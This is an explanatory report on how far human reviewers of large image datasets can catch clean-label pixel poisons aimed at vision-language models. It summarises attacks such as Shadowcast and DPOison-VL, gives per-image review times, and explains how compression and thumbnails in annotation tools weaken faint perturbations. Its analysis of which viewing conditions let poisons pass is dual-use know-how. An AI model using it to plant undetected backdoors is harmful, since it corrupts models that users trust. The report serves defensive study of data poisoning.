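# What human reviewers of large image datasets can realistically inspect

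## What are reviewers of image datasets asked to check, and what is a pixel-level poison?

An image dataset is a collection of pictures, usually with labels, captions or questions and answers, that developers use to train or test an AI model. Developers now use the largest datasets for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. People label the images, correct one another's labels, and occasionally examine a finished dataset for errors, bias or illegal material.

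Security researchers also worry about data poisoning, in which someone plants training examples (poisons) to change what a model learns. One type of poison is an ordinary-looking photograph with very small changes to its pixels. Researchers who build such images to study the threat often state that human inspection would miss them. In practice, "human inspection" covers several quite different jobs, so how useful their claim is to a dataset's owner depends on what the inspection involves.

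### Two kinds of collection

Vision-language models are trained in stages that use different data. Developers begin with hundreds of millions or billions of image-text pairs that software gathers from web pages. The text isn't written for training models. Most of it is alt-text, the short description that a web author attaches to an image, or the title of the page. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes LAION-5B, an open collection of 5.85 billion pairs. Its makers filtered the pairs with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports on a set of 100 billion pairs with no quality filter.

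The image encoder, a part of the model, learns from pairs like these to turn a picture into a long list of numbers. In the most common method, it is trained together with a text encoder, which does the same for text, so that a picture's numbers are close to those of its own text and far from those of other texts. Two photographs of terriers get similar numbers because similar words came with them. Everything the model later does with a picture starts from these numbers.

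The instruction-tuning corpus, used afterwards, is a smaller set of images with questions and answers, or prompts and responses, that teaches the model to follow requests. Developers connect the image encoder to a language model, usually leave the encoder unchanged, and train the remaining parts to produce the written answer. Some of these sets contain a few thousand pairs, while *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) merged more than 200 public datasets into a corpus of 24 million samples and 17 million images. At both stages, training ties whatever words accompany a picture to the encoder's numbers for that picture.

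### Annotation, quality checking and auditing

The names of the jobs are not settled. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth Adds Built-in Workflows for the Verification and Adjustment* (2019), which announced a label-checking feature for Amazon's annotation service, used "audit workflows" for what most researchers would call quality checking. It is clearer to distinguish the jobs by who does them and what question that person has to answer.

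Annotation means attaching labels, boxes, outlines or captions to images. Most of it is done by paid workers, either on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or as employees of annotation companies. They are asked what is in the picture, or some narrower version of that question. The best-documented case is ImageNet, an influential computer vision dataset of more than a million images in 1,000 classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the procedure. ImageNet's creators collected candidate images for each class from search engines, then showed workers a description of the class and a grid of candidates. The workers were told to select every image that contained an object of that class, ignoring clutter and occlusion. An image entered the dataset once a convincing majority of workers had selected it.

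These workers confirmed labels that a search engine had already proposed, so their task was close to quality checking, but they were the first people in the process to look at the images. They did not know what the other classes were, so a worker who saw one breed of terrier under the name of another had little reason to object. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that annotators are ineffective at filtering out errors under this arrangement. A worker who noticed a faint, odd texture across a picture of a whippet would have had even less reason to leave it out, because the picture did contain a whippet.

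Quality checkers review annotations to see whether each label, box or outline is right. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) studied this process at four annotation companies, where annotators work in small teams under an experienced quality-assurance worker. After an annotator submits work, the quality-assurance worker opens each annotation, changes anything that seems wrong and sends the result to the customer. Some customers then have their own experts check the annotations again.

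Even on that question, the second check achieved little. In the study, 216 annotators at the four companies and 708 on Mechanical Turk outlined surgical instruments in frames from keyhole surgery. About a fifth of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for the pay. At the companies, 34 quality-assurance workers checked the annotations. When they had detailed instructions, their checks left the median score for overlap with a reference outline unchanged at two companies and produced a relative gain of less than 2% at the other two. Most of the severe errors, such as an instrument the annotator had missed, remained. Improving the annotators' written instructions raised quality far more than the extra checking did. Surgical video is a specialised case, and the gain from checking might be larger on street scenes or product photographs. Still, these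 checkers could see every annotation and knew what kind of fault to look for.

Quality-checking software directs reviewers to the same kind of fault. CVAT's *Complete workflow guide for organizations* describes how work in CVAT, a widely used annotation tool, passes from an annotator to a validator and then to export. The validator clicks on a region of the image and reports an issue. CVAT's *Manual QA and Review* lists two ready-made complaints, "incorrect position" and "incorrect attribute", and both refer to the label. In Amazon's service, which closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, workers either judge whether existing labels are correct or adjust them, according to AWS's *Label verification and adjustment*. The standard in AWS's *Image Label Verification* is what is "directly observable in the real world". For large volumes, AWS also proposed showing workers a batch of items that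 share one label and asking them to mark any that do not belong.

Both tools let reviewers type a free comment, so they could report a picture that looked tampered with. But nothing on the screen prompts them to do so, and newer checklists don't prompt for it either. *FineVLA* (2026), which concerns instructions for robots, lists seven checks for reviewers to make on each video, all of which compare the text with what the video shows. They include the order of the steps, the identity of the object, the direction of motion and whether the text describes events that never happened.

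An audit examines a dataset that already exists. The builders may audit it before release, or outside researchers may do so years later. Auditors can in principle check anything, including whether the labels are accurate, whether the dataset contains illegal material and whether someone has altered the files. In practice, builders tend to check whether their own pipeline worked. For each source that went into FineVision, a reviewer assessed the plan for converting it to a common format, examined a trial run and then audited a random sample of the output. The reviewers checked whether the conversion had used all of the original annotations and whether the formatting was right and varied enough, and they spot-checked for safety. Software did the rest of the cleaning, such as discarding files that would not open and looking for near-duplicate images. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large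 Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a smaller audit of the same type, in which people compared machine-written captions with their images. Most captions matched, but some contradicted the image.

Tsipras and colleagues carried out a careful outside audit of ImageNet. They took 10,000 images, ten from each class, and had new workers name every object in each image and pick the main one. Of these images, 2,156 contained objects from more than one class, and in 650 of those, most workers chose a main object other than the one in ImageNet's label. The audit found faults that had gone uncorrected through years of use, but they were all labelling faults, because the workers were asked to judge labelling.

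Developers of instruction-tuning sets now use AI models for part of this work, grading each sample, again on its content. Wiedmann and colleagues had two such models score every exchange in FineVision from 1 to 5 on points such as formatting and how far an answer depends on the image. *Evian* (2026), which proposes a method of this kind, notes that earlier AI judges have shown bias and instability, and calls reliable curation at scale an open problem.

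### What a clean-label poison is

The crudest way to poison an image-text dataset is to give images the wrong captions, such as a caption about cats under a photograph of a dog. Anyone doing the jobs above has a fair chance of catching this, because they look for captions that don't match their images. In a clean-label poison, the caption is correct, but the image encoder represents the picture incorrectly.

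In one example from the research literature, a reviewer approves a photograph of Joe Biden with a caption about Joe Biden. Small changes spread over the photograph's pixels make the encoder's numbers for it resemble those for a photograph of Donald Trump. In training, the model links the caption about Biden to these Trump-like numbers. When a user later uploads an unaltered photograph of Trump and asks who it is, the model answers that it is Biden. A search through the training captions would find no false statement.

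The attack depends on tiny pixel changes that affect an encoder much more than a person. An encoder computes its numbers from all the pixel values at once, so many such changes can add up to a large shift in those numbers if they all push in the same direction. A person sees the same changes as faint grain or doesn't notice them.

Researchers state the size of the changes as a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow to any pixel value. A digital photograph normally stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to rise or fall by up to 8, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget does not limit how many values can change, so every pixel in the image may be altered.

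Such images can reach a training set through public repositories. *CBV* (2026), which studies a related attack where the model misbehaves only when a picture contains a particular trigger, assumes an adversary who publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository and has no other influence on training. Open corpora come from public hubs and repositories. Wiedmann and colleagues gathered theirs from dataset hosting sites, shared cloud folders, code repositories and project web pages. A person who looks over the incoming data is therefore one of the few safeguards that can keep a published poison out of a trained model.

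### What the claims of invisibility rest on

In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) presented what they describe as the first stealthy poisoning attack on vision-language models. They poisoned instruction-tuning data, which developers curate more carefully than web data. Mismatched image-text pairs would stand out there, and this is partly why they chose clean-label poisons, in which the text matches the visible image. They added between 5 and 200 poisons, made under a perturbation budget of 8/255, to 3,500 clean images with detailed descriptions, and trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on the mixture.

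In two tasks, Xu and colleagues tried to make the model give a false label, naming Trump as Biden in one and mistaking a car's check-engine light for a low-fuel light in the other. They counted a success when the model, given a new, unaltered picture, gave the planted answer without mentioning the true one. About 30 poisons, under 1% of the set, brought success rates above 60%. With about 50, or 1.4%, success passed 95% for the politicians and 80% for the warning lights. Scores on two standard tests of visual question answering hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the poisoning. Two other tasks aimed at persuasion, such as having the model describe a hamburger and fries as nutritious. Success is harder to interpret there because, in one of these tasks, the unpoisoned model already described video games as good for physical health for about half of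 the test images.

Xu and colleagues call their poisons "undetectable by human inspection", and list this as one of the method's three distinguishing properties in a table comparing types of attack. The paper's human evaluation tested the model's answers. Eleven participants completed 18 surveys of 30 items each. For each item, they judged whether the model's answer expressed the planted idea, then rated how coherent the answer was and how well it fitted the image. The images were the unaltered test pictures that the model had answered questions about, so no participant saw a poison.

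The appendix doesn't test visibility either. It contains the survey's instructions, two sample questions, and examples of poisons next to the clean originals. Xu and colleagues describe the two there as "almost indistinguishable" and the poisons as difficult to detect, a milder claim than the one in the main text. The evidence for invisibility is thus the researchers' own impression of image pairs they had made themselves. That impression may well be correct, but they knew which images were poisoned and could compare them with the clean originals, which no dataset reviewer has.

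Two years later, in October 2026, *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) extended the claim to preference data, still without testing it on people. Developers use preference data after instruction tuning to refine a model's behaviour. Each example consists of an image, a question, a better answer and a worse one, and training pushes the model towards the better answer. Jian and Yang left the questions, answers and ranking correct and changed only the images, again within 8/255. Adding about 250 poisoned examples to a clean set of 12,283, or 2% more, was enough to make a small model call red traffic lights green in 98% of test images. With the same share of poison, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on the Trump and Biden task, while a task about the colour of cars needed 5% to reach 66.5%. Random noise under the same cap had almost no effect, so the harm depends on the pattern of the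 changes and not just their size.

Jian and Yang write that the perturbations are imperceptible and that human annotators would find the poisoned examples hard to detect. They support this with image-similarity measures and an AI judge. The typical change to a pixel value was about 5 steps out of 255, below the cap of 8. On another measure, where 1 means that two images are identical, the poisons scored between 0.87 and 0.90. Jian and Yang do not say at what score a person would begin to notice a difference, so these figures show how much the images changed but not whether the changes are visible. The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-luna, compared each original with its poisoned version for consistency of meaning. This is a reasonable way to check that a traffic light still looks like a traffic light, but an image can keep its meaning and still have visible grain. The paper's human evaluation, which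 Jian and Yang did themselves, again covered the model's answers.

The *CBV* study also lists escaping human inspection as one of its objectives. None of these papers describes the inspector, who could be a crowd worker picking images of whippets out of a grid, a quality-assurance worker correcting the outline of a surgical instrument, one of FineVision's reviewers checking a random sample for fields dropped by the conversion script, or a researcher comparing an image with its clean original. There is no reason to expect the same result from all of them, so a claim about human inspection means little unless it specifies who is inspecting, what they are shown, how long they look, and what they are asked to check.

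## How many seconds does a person spend on each image?

A person labelling images typically spends one or two seconds answering a yes-or-no question about a picture, seven to thirty seconds drawing a box around an object, and more than a minute tracing an object's outline. Most published timings come from researchers who wanted to make annotation cheaper and so had to find out which steps took the most time.

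### Times by type of task

The quickest common task is to say whether a picture shows a given thing. Krishna, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction*, timed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers doing this at their own pace. The workers averaged 1.5 seconds for "a dog", 1.7 for "a person riding a motorcycle" and 1.9 for "eating breakfast".

Annotators slow down when they also have to mark where the object is. *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) compares several ways of doing this, from a single click to a full outline. Many datasets use boxes, which are tight rectangles around objects. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) gives times per box for Open Images, a Google dataset with 15.4 million boxes, alongside older times for ImageNet. *PanorAMS* (2022) gives times for city scenes where workers corrected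 boxes proposed by software.

| Task | Time per item | Source | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an image shows a given thing | 1.7 s (mean) | Krishna and colleagues | 2016, reprinted 2021 |
| Say which classes on a list are present | 1 s per class | Bearman and colleagues | 2015 |
| Click once on an object | 2.4 s (median) | Bearman and colleagues | 2015 |
| Confirm a relationship between two objects, such as "woman holds tennis ball" | 2.6 s (mean) | Kuznetsova and colleagues | 2018 |
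| Accept or reject a box drawn by software | 3.5 s (mean) | Kuznetsova and colleagues | 2018 |
| Draw a box by clicking the object's four outermost points | 7.4 s (mean) | Kuznetsova and colleagues | 2018 |
| Correct or delete a box drawn by software | 8.9 s (median) | *PanorAMS* | 2022 |
| Check another worker's box (ImageNet) | 9.0 s (median) | Kuznetsova and colleagues | 2018 |
| Draw a loose squiggle on an object | 10.9 s | Bearman and colleagues | 2015 |
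| Draw a box from its corners (ImageNet) | 25.5 s (median) | Kuznetsova and colleagues | 2018 |
| Trace the outline of one object | 79 s (mean) | Bearman and colleagues | 2015 |

Some of these times add up within an image. A worker checking for 20 classes spends about 20 seconds on each image, one second per class, answering questions such as whether it contains a sheep or a bus. The figure for outlines comes from COCO, a widely used dataset that reportedly took 22 hours of work per 1,000 outlines, or about 79 seconds each. Bearman and colleagues also cite a lower estimate of 54 seconds.

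Captions also take a long time, but mainly because of the writing. Krishna and colleagues point out that people answer yes-or-no questions as fast as they can perceive and decide, while typing speed limits tasks such as writing and transcription. For example, a 60-word description takes a minute and a half to type at 40 words a minute, and 24 seconds to speak at 150 words a minute.

### How workers labelled ImageNet

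ImageNet's workers picked images from grids of 48 candidates, using a description of the class that included a link to Wikipedia. The number of people who judged each image varied. As Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, at least ten workers voted on an initial sample from each class, and software then estimated how much agreement the remaining images needed. An image might need five votes to be labeled a Burmese cat, but fewer to be labeled a cat.

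In slides from 2010, ImageNet's planners assumed a speed of two images a second. They noted that one fixation, the pause in which the eye rests on one spot, lasts about 200 milliseconds, which leaves time for about two fixations per image. In practice the workers were probably slower. Wikipedia's article on ImageNet gives an average of 50 images a minute, or 1.2 seconds each. This figure is second-hand, but it is not far from the 1.7 seconds that Krishna and colleagues measured. At these speeds a worker finishes a grid in 60 to 80 seconds.

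Short looks were enough for the question the workers had to answer. Russakovsky and colleagues report that a separate group of people checked 80 ImageNet categories and judged an average of 99.7% of the images to be correct.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the same procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 images. At least ten workers judged each grid, which again held 48 candidates. The new grid showed more detail than the original, which fit on one screen, but workers had to scroll to see all of it. To check the workers' answers, the researchers placed at least six images from the original ImageNet in every grid, three from the class in question and three from a similar class.

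The researchers then reviewed every selected image themselves and replaced the ones they rejected, which took 33 rounds. Their screen showed ten candidates above ten original images of the same class. They rejected blurry and "overly edited" pictures, among others, so they considered image quality as well as content. But even these reviewers, who had built the dataset and were checking a small test set, saw 20 pictures at a time.

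Several short looks at an image are not equivalent to one long look. If ten people each spend 1.5 seconds on an image, it receives 15 seconds of attention in total, but each person starts from scratch, so all ten can miss a detail that takes five seconds to find.

### Ten images a second

Krishna and colleagues found that workers can label simple content in far less than a second. Their technique, first published in 2016, is based on rapid serial visual presentation, where items appear in quick succession. They argue that workers on Mechanical Turk are slow because platforms punish mistakes, so they told their workers to expect to miss some images and corrected the errors statistically.

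To choose a speed, the researchers first let people work at their own pace, then shortened the display time until the results suffered. For photographs they settled on 100 milliseconds per image. The worker sees a countdown, then a stream of 100 images, and presses the space bar whenever a dog appears. There is always a delay before the press. In a calibration test with coloured dot patterns, it averaged 378 milliseconds from when the target appeared, so at ten images a second, the third image after the dog is on the screen when the worker presses.

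Software therefore treats each press as evidence about several images. It gives the most weight to the image that appeared one typical reaction time before the press, and less to its neighbours, following a bell curve. The width of the curve depends on the spread of reaction times, which had a standard deviation of 92 milliseconds in the calibration test. With these numbers, an image one place from the peak gets a little over half the peak's weight, and an image two places away gets about a tenth.

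One worker's presses leave a lot of doubt about which image prompted them, so five workers see the same images, each in a different random order. A cat that came just before the dog in one worker's stream will probably be far from it in another's. When the software adds up the weights, the dog therefore has some from nearly every worker and the cat does not. The software combines this total with an image classifier's estimate of how likely each picture is to show a dog, and labels the pictures whose combined score passes a threshold.

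The researchers tested this on 10,000 images. With the usual method, three workers each spent 1.7 seconds on an image, for a total of 5.1 seconds. With the stream, five workers spent a combined half a second on each image. In both cases, 97% of the images given the label were labeled correctly. Workers found 81% of the images that should have received the label with the stream, compared with 96% with the usual method. In the motorcycle task, using ten workers instead of five closed this gap.

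These statistics can correct late presses and occasional misses because the workers' presses still cluster around the right images. If workers cannot see a difference at that speed, they press for altered and unaltered images alike, and adding more workers does not help. The method works for dogs because people recognise a familiar object almost immediately. When the researchers instead asked workers to press the key for pictures without a dog, workers caught 31% of the targets, compared with 94% for pictures with a dog. The researchers had to slow the stream to 500 milliseconds per image to reach 90%. They explained that a person has to scan the whole picture to be sure it has no dog, and concluded that the technique performs poorly for finding rare anomalies.

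Faint grain in a photograph would almost certainly be harder to spot. A display of 100 milliseconds lasts about half a fixation, so the worker can look at only one spot, and people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. A poison's pixel changes can cover that spot too, but the worker would have to tell them apart from ordinary camera noise or compression without a second look. Krishna and colleagues did not test whether workers can do this. Heavy noise might stand out even in a fast stream, but researchers who make poisons try to keep the changes much fainter.

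### Pay and pace

Crowd workers usually earn a fixed sum per task, however long it takes. An early task, shown in lecture slides from Georgia Tech, offered one cent for answering "Is this a dog?" When Tsipras and colleagues re-examined ImageNet's labels, they paid $0.20 for a grid of 48 images, or about 0.4 cents per image. A worker who spends 1.5 seconds on each image finishes the grid in 72 seconds and earns $10 an hour. At ten seconds per image, the grid takes eight minutes and the hourly rate drops to $1.50. Workers therefore have a strong reason to move quickly, though these figures are calculated and don't show how long they actually spend.

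Workers also have a reason to look carefully, because platforms can refuse to pay for work with errors. Krishna and colleagues write that this leads workers to examine even simple images in case they are exceptions. To find careless workers, researchers plant images whose answers they already know. Bearman and colleagues, for instance, put ten in every task of 50 images and required at least eight correct answers. These checks cover only the question workers are asked, so a worker asked to identify an animal would not lose money for overlooking a strange texture in the grass.

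Paying more per image gets workers to spend longer on each one, but they use the time to answer the requester's question. Tsipras and colleagues paid workers $0.08 per image, about 19 times the per-image rate in the grid, to name the objects in each picture and pick the main one.

Developers also set time limits for their in-house annotators. To qualify for work on Open Images, Google's annotators drew 800 practice boxes. They passed only if the boxes were accurate and took no more than 20 seconds each. The feedback screen in training showed the elapsed time.

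### Where the extra seconds go

The timings suggest that when an annotator works on one picture for a minute, most of the extra time goes to moving their hand. The longer time therefore may not make them more likely to notice something odd about the picture.

The time needed to draw a box around an object depends on the method. ImageNet's workers started from the corners of the box, which often lie outside the object, so they had to adjust the box several times before it fitted. Google's annotators instead clicked on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points. They took 7.4 seconds per box, compared with 25.5 for ImageNet's workers, and Kuznetsova and colleagues found their boxes accurate enough to drop the separate check. The comparison is not exact because the images and annotators were different, but both groups had to find and recognise an object, so most of the 18 seconds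 saved had probably gone to positioning the box. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017), which introduced the faster technique, puts the median for an ImageNet box at 55 seconds once the time spent on rejected boxes is included.

The difference is larger for outlines. In Bearman and colleagues' study, a worker needed 2.4 seconds to find an object and click on it. If an outline takes 79 seconds, the worker spends more than 70 of them tracing the edge.

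*On Smart Gaze based Annotation of Histopathology Images* (Mariam, Afzal and colleagues, 2022) came close to measuring looking time separately from drawing time. Two pathologists searched slides of mouth cancer for keratin pearls (rounded masses of cells and protein) while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Labelling by gaze took 57.6% less time per label than drawing boxes with a mouse, and 85% less than tracing freehand. The study was small and keratin pearls are fairly easy to spot, but the results suggest that experts spend most of their annotation time drawing.

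Tracing an object's outline forces the annotator to look closely at the pixels along its edge. A poison may well have changed some of those pixels, so tracing probably offers a better chance of accidental discovery than any other routine job. But an annotator tracing a dog is concentrating on where the dog ends and has little reason to study the fur inside the outline or the wall behind it.

Annotators also spend less time on work that already looks right. In *PanorAMS*, workers took a median of 8.9 seconds per box in the first round of corrections, 5.9 in the second and 4.4 in the third, because there was less to correct each time. A clean-label poisoned image has a correct label, so a reviewer has nothing to fix and can move on quickly.

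### Two seconds per aerial tile

Almost all of these tasks involve naming or locating objects. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that comes closer to inspecting a surface, in which 187 people judged damage to buildings after hurricanes and other disasters. They used Labelbox, a commercial annotation tool, to label 43,223 tiles that the researchers had cut from drone, crewed-aircraft and satellite images. The buildings were already outlined, and the annotators chose a damage level for each one.

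The median time was 2 seconds for a drone tile, 4 for a tile from a crewed aircraft and 8 for a satellite tile. When the researchers divided the time by the number of building outlines in the tile, the medians were much closer, at 2.0, 1.29 and 1.66 seconds. Annotators spent a quarter as long on a drone tile as on a satellite tile, although the drone tile contained 64 times as many pixels. Labelbox recorded only whole seconds, and mostly different people worked on the three tile types, so small differences mean little. But the time depended on how many judgements the annotator had to make rather than on how much detail the picture contained.

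Pay per image cannot explain this speed, because 179 of the 187 annotators were school students who volunteered in return for guest lectures and community-service hours. People seem to move on once they feel able to answer the question, whether or not they are paid per image.

After the first round, a single reviewer checked each tile and could approve, edit or reject the labels. A committee then rechecked the buildings and set the final labels. These differed from 25% of the annotators' original labels for images from crewed aircraft and 37% for satellite images. The single review reduced those figures to 14% and 21%. For drone images, the committee changed about 7% of the reviewed labels. These percentages measure disagreement with the committee rather than error, because the committee could also have misjudged the damage on the ground.

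The reviewers' changes were usually sound. When a reviewer altered an annotator's label, the committee kept the new one in 83% of cases for crewed-aircraft imagery and 77% for satellite imagery. But the reviewers missed many wrong damage levels even though they were looking for them, and most of the committee's corrections were to labels that a reviewer had approved without change.

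## How does the picture on a reviewer's screen differ from the file used in training?

Even a careful reviewer may see a different version of a picture from the one used in training. Review tools often show a copy that has been shrunk or compressed to load quickly, and the developer's own software has usually resized the training copy too. Small pixel changes can remain in one copy and fade in the other, depending on how coarse they are and how each program processes the picture.

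### Compressed copies in CVAT

CVAT keeps two versions of each picture. According to CVAT's *Workspace*, the tool shows annotators a compressed version to reduce traffic between the server and the browser, and uses the original for automatic annotation and for exporting datasets. A model that proposes labels therefore works from the original, as does any model later trained on the exported images.

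In CVAT, whoever creates a task sets the image quality from 5 (highly compressed) to 100 (not compressed). CVAT recommends adjusting it only when the images contain small objects that are not visible, so a team labelling dogs or cars has little reason to change it.

The default image quality depends on the software that creates the task. CVAT's *DataRequest class reference*, written for programmers, lists quality as a required setting for image tasks, with no default. Mintlify's *task commands*, a guide to CVAT's command-line tool, gives a default of 70. For images sent to CVAT for labelling from FiftyOne, a program for browsing datasets, Voxel51's *CVAT Integration* gives a default of 75. An example in CVAT's *Command line interface (CLI)* also uses 75.

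Annotators may have no easy way to see the original. Lightrun's *Allow task to request data using quality=original* reproduces a 2021 request from a user with five-megapixel images who noticed that CVAT's annotation page requested compressed data from the server. The user tried every combination of settings, found none that loaded the originals, and eventually edited the code. CVAT may have added an option since then. A dataset's owner could use the command-line tool, which downloads originals by default and compressed frames on request, to get both versions and compare them to see exactly what compression has removed.

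The same design appears in document-capture software. ABBYY's *Image display quality* describes operators working from a smaller black-and-white copy of each page while the software uses the original for recognition and export.

### Thumbnails and originals in other tools

FiftyOne is more a tool for auditors than for annotators. Its main screen is a grid of pictures, and clicking one opens a larger view. According to Voxel51's *Using the FiftyOne App*, the grid zooms in automatically when high-resolution images would take up too much memory, so fewer appear at once. A team can also store small thumbnails, for example 128 pixels wide, for the grid to load instead of the full files. The full version is still available, but Good First Issue's *[FR] Add a keyboard shortcut to switch between media fields* (2024) reproduces a user's complaint that switching between versions took several clicks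 and was "pretty slow". A reviewer who spends two seconds on each picture is unlikely to switch often.

Engineers also look at images in Weights & Biases, a service for tracking training runs. Its shared cloud version loads thumbnails by default but has a setting to load the full-resolution originals.

The only evidence for Labelbox, the tool that Manzini and colleagues' annotators used, is one complaint on the company's forum. In *Low resolution issue*, a user reported that images uploaded at 800 by 1,600 pixels looked much worse in the editor, even when the user zoomed in. An employee asked for a support ticket so an engineer could investigate. The cause could have been a general policy, a fault or something about that user's files.

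Two other common annotation tools, the open-source Label Studio and Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth, usually give the worker's browser a link to the original file instead of making a display copy. The browser may still have to shrink the picture to fit the page.

### What shrinking does to small changes

Most software shrinks a photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels. To reduce a picture from 1,024 pixels across to 128, it replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels with one pixel set to the block's average value. If someone has shifted each pixel value by 8 levels, up or down at random, the shifts nearly cancel out in most blocks, so the average hardly changes.

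The average of *n* independent changes is typically smaller than a single change by a factor of the square root of *n*. A block of *k* by *k* pixels contains *k*² changes, so averaging divides their typical size by *k*. Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels a side to 128 therefore reduces changes of 8 levels to about 1 level. Shrinking one from 336 pixels a side to 128, a factor of about 2.6, reduces them to about 3 levels.

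Image files store whole levels, so rounding removes a little more of the change. When the typical change is 1 level, over a third of the values in the thumbnail are identical to what they would be without tampering.

A poison's changes form a pattern in which neighbouring pixels may change together, so less of the change cancels out than if each pixel changed independently. If the changes come in patches 4 pixels square, a block of 8 by 8 pixels contains only four independent patches, and averaging the block reduces a change of 8 levels to 4 instead of 1. If the change is broad, such as a slight brightening of one side of a face, all 64 pixels change in the same direction and the full 8 levels remain.

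The result also depends on how the software shrinks the image. Some software keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. The smaller version then contains fewer altered pixels, but those that remain are altered by as much as before.

Shrinking also affects reviewers who open the original file. A phone photograph may be 4,000 pixels wide, while the panel on a review page has room for 1,000. If the browser averages pixels to shrink the picture, random changes of 8 levels become changes of 2. To see the stored pixels, the reviewer has to zoom in until each one fills at least one screen pixel.

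### What JPEG compression does to them

JPEG, the usual format for compressed photographs, also treats fine and coarse changes differently. The encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which range from even brightness through broad waves to something like a fine checkerboard. For each pattern, it calculates a coefficient, which measures how much of the pattern the block contains, and rounds it to a multiple of a step size. Most of the loss happens in this rounding. The steps are larger for finer patterns, because people see fine detail less well, and a lower quality setting makes all the steps larger.

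If each of the 64 pixels in a block of clear sky changes by 8 levels, up or down at random, the squared changes add up to 64 × 8², or 4,096. Converting the pixels to coefficients preserves this sum. Because the changes are random, the sum is spread evenly over the 64 coefficients. The squared change in each coefficient is therefore about 64, so each coefficient typically shifts by 8.

At quality 75, the rounding steps for brightness in the standard JPEG table range from 5 to 61. In a plain patch of sky, nearly all the coefficients start close to zero, so a shift of less than half a step rounds back to zero. Where the step is 61, a shift has to exceed 30 to remain after rounding. That is nearly four times the typical size, so almost none do. Where the step is 5, the threshold is only 2.5, and about three-quarters of the shifts exceed it.

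JPEG compression barely alters a broad change in brightness. Raising all 64 pixels in a block by 8 levels changes only the coefficient for even brightness, which shifts by 64. At quality 75, that coefficient is rounded to a multiple of 8, so the shift is exactly eight steps and rounding doesn't alter it.

The table gives the same calculation for several settings. A pattern counts as mostly erased if, in a plain area, rounding removes random changes of 8 levels from it at least 95% of the time.

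| JPEG quality | Where it occurs | Smallest and largest step | Patterns mostly erased, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | The standard table without scaling | 10 and 121 | 43 |
| 70 | Default in CVAT's command-line tool | 6 and 73 | 36 |
| 75 | Default when FiftyOne sends images to CVAT | 5 and 61 | 27 |
| 90 | A common high-quality setting | 2 and 24 | 0 |
| 100 | CVAT's highest setting | 1 and 1 | 0 |

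These figures assume that CVAT's quality number works as it does in most JPEG software.

Compression at quality 70 or 75 thus erases the finest patterns but doesn't hide strong random noise. Much of the noise survives in the coarser patterns, and rounding can even strengthen it. With a step of 20, for example, a shift of 11 becomes 20. Across all 64 patterns in a plain area at quality 75, random changes of 8 levels shrink to just under 7 and look blotchier. Weaker changes lose a larger share of their strength. Changes of 5 levels, about the typical size in Jian and Yang's poisons, fall to about 3.5 if they are random.

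Thumbnails lose far more of the changes made to an image, because software shrinks the image first and then often compresses it as a JPEG, which rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a set step. Once shrinking has reduced the changes to about 1 level, they rarely move a coefficient by even half of the smallest step at quality 75. In a plain area, where most coefficients are close to zero, rounding therefore removes almost all of the change. In fur or grass, the coefficients are not close to zero, and a small shift can make one round to the next multiple. More of the change survives there, but the texture makes it harder to see.

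The calculation so far covers only brightness, but a poison can change the red, green and blue values separately. Brightness is a weighted average of the three, so if each changes independently by 8 levels, brightness typically changes by only about 5, and the rest is a change of colour. JPEG preserves colour less well than brightness. Adobe's *qlt*, the documentation for an image server's quality setting, notes that typical encoders store colour at reduced resolution. Often one colour value covers four pixels, which halves random colour changes before any rounding.

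Adobe also writes that images saved at a quality above 90 often look the same as uncompressed ones. A team that wants its annotators to have a chance of noticing faint grain could avoid most of the problem by using a setting in that range, though the downloads would be larger.

### What a person can see on the screen

Whether a reviewer can see the remaining changes depends partly on how large they appear. Vision researchers study this by showing an observer light and dark stripes and lowering the contrast until the observer can no longer see the stripes. They measure how fine the stripes are in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the visual field. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.

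People are most sensitive to stripes of roughly 3 to 5 cycles per degree of visual angle, which they can see at a contrast of 1% or less. At around 20 cycles per degree they need several per cent, and beyond 50 or 60 they see only an even grey at any contrast. Sensitivity also falls for very broad, gradual changes, so reviewers can miss a slight brightening of half a face that has no clear edge, even though it survives both shrinking and compression.

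A pixel on a 24-inch full-HD monitor is about 0.28 millimetres wide. From 60 centimetres away, about 38 pixels fit into one degree of visual angle, so the finest stripes the monitor can show, one pixel light and one pixel dark, have about 19 cycles per degree. On a typical screen, stripes that alternate between 8 levels above and 8 below mid-grey have a contrast of about 14%. The contrast falls to about 5% with 3 levels and under 2% with 1 level.

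Together, these figures suggest that a reviewer viewing the original at full size can see changes of 8 levels from pixel to pixel on a plain grey area. Changes of 3 levels are near the limit of visibility, and changes of 1 level are below it. Doubling the viewing distance to 120 centimetres doubles the cycles per degree to about 38, where even a contrast of 14% is probably too weak to see.

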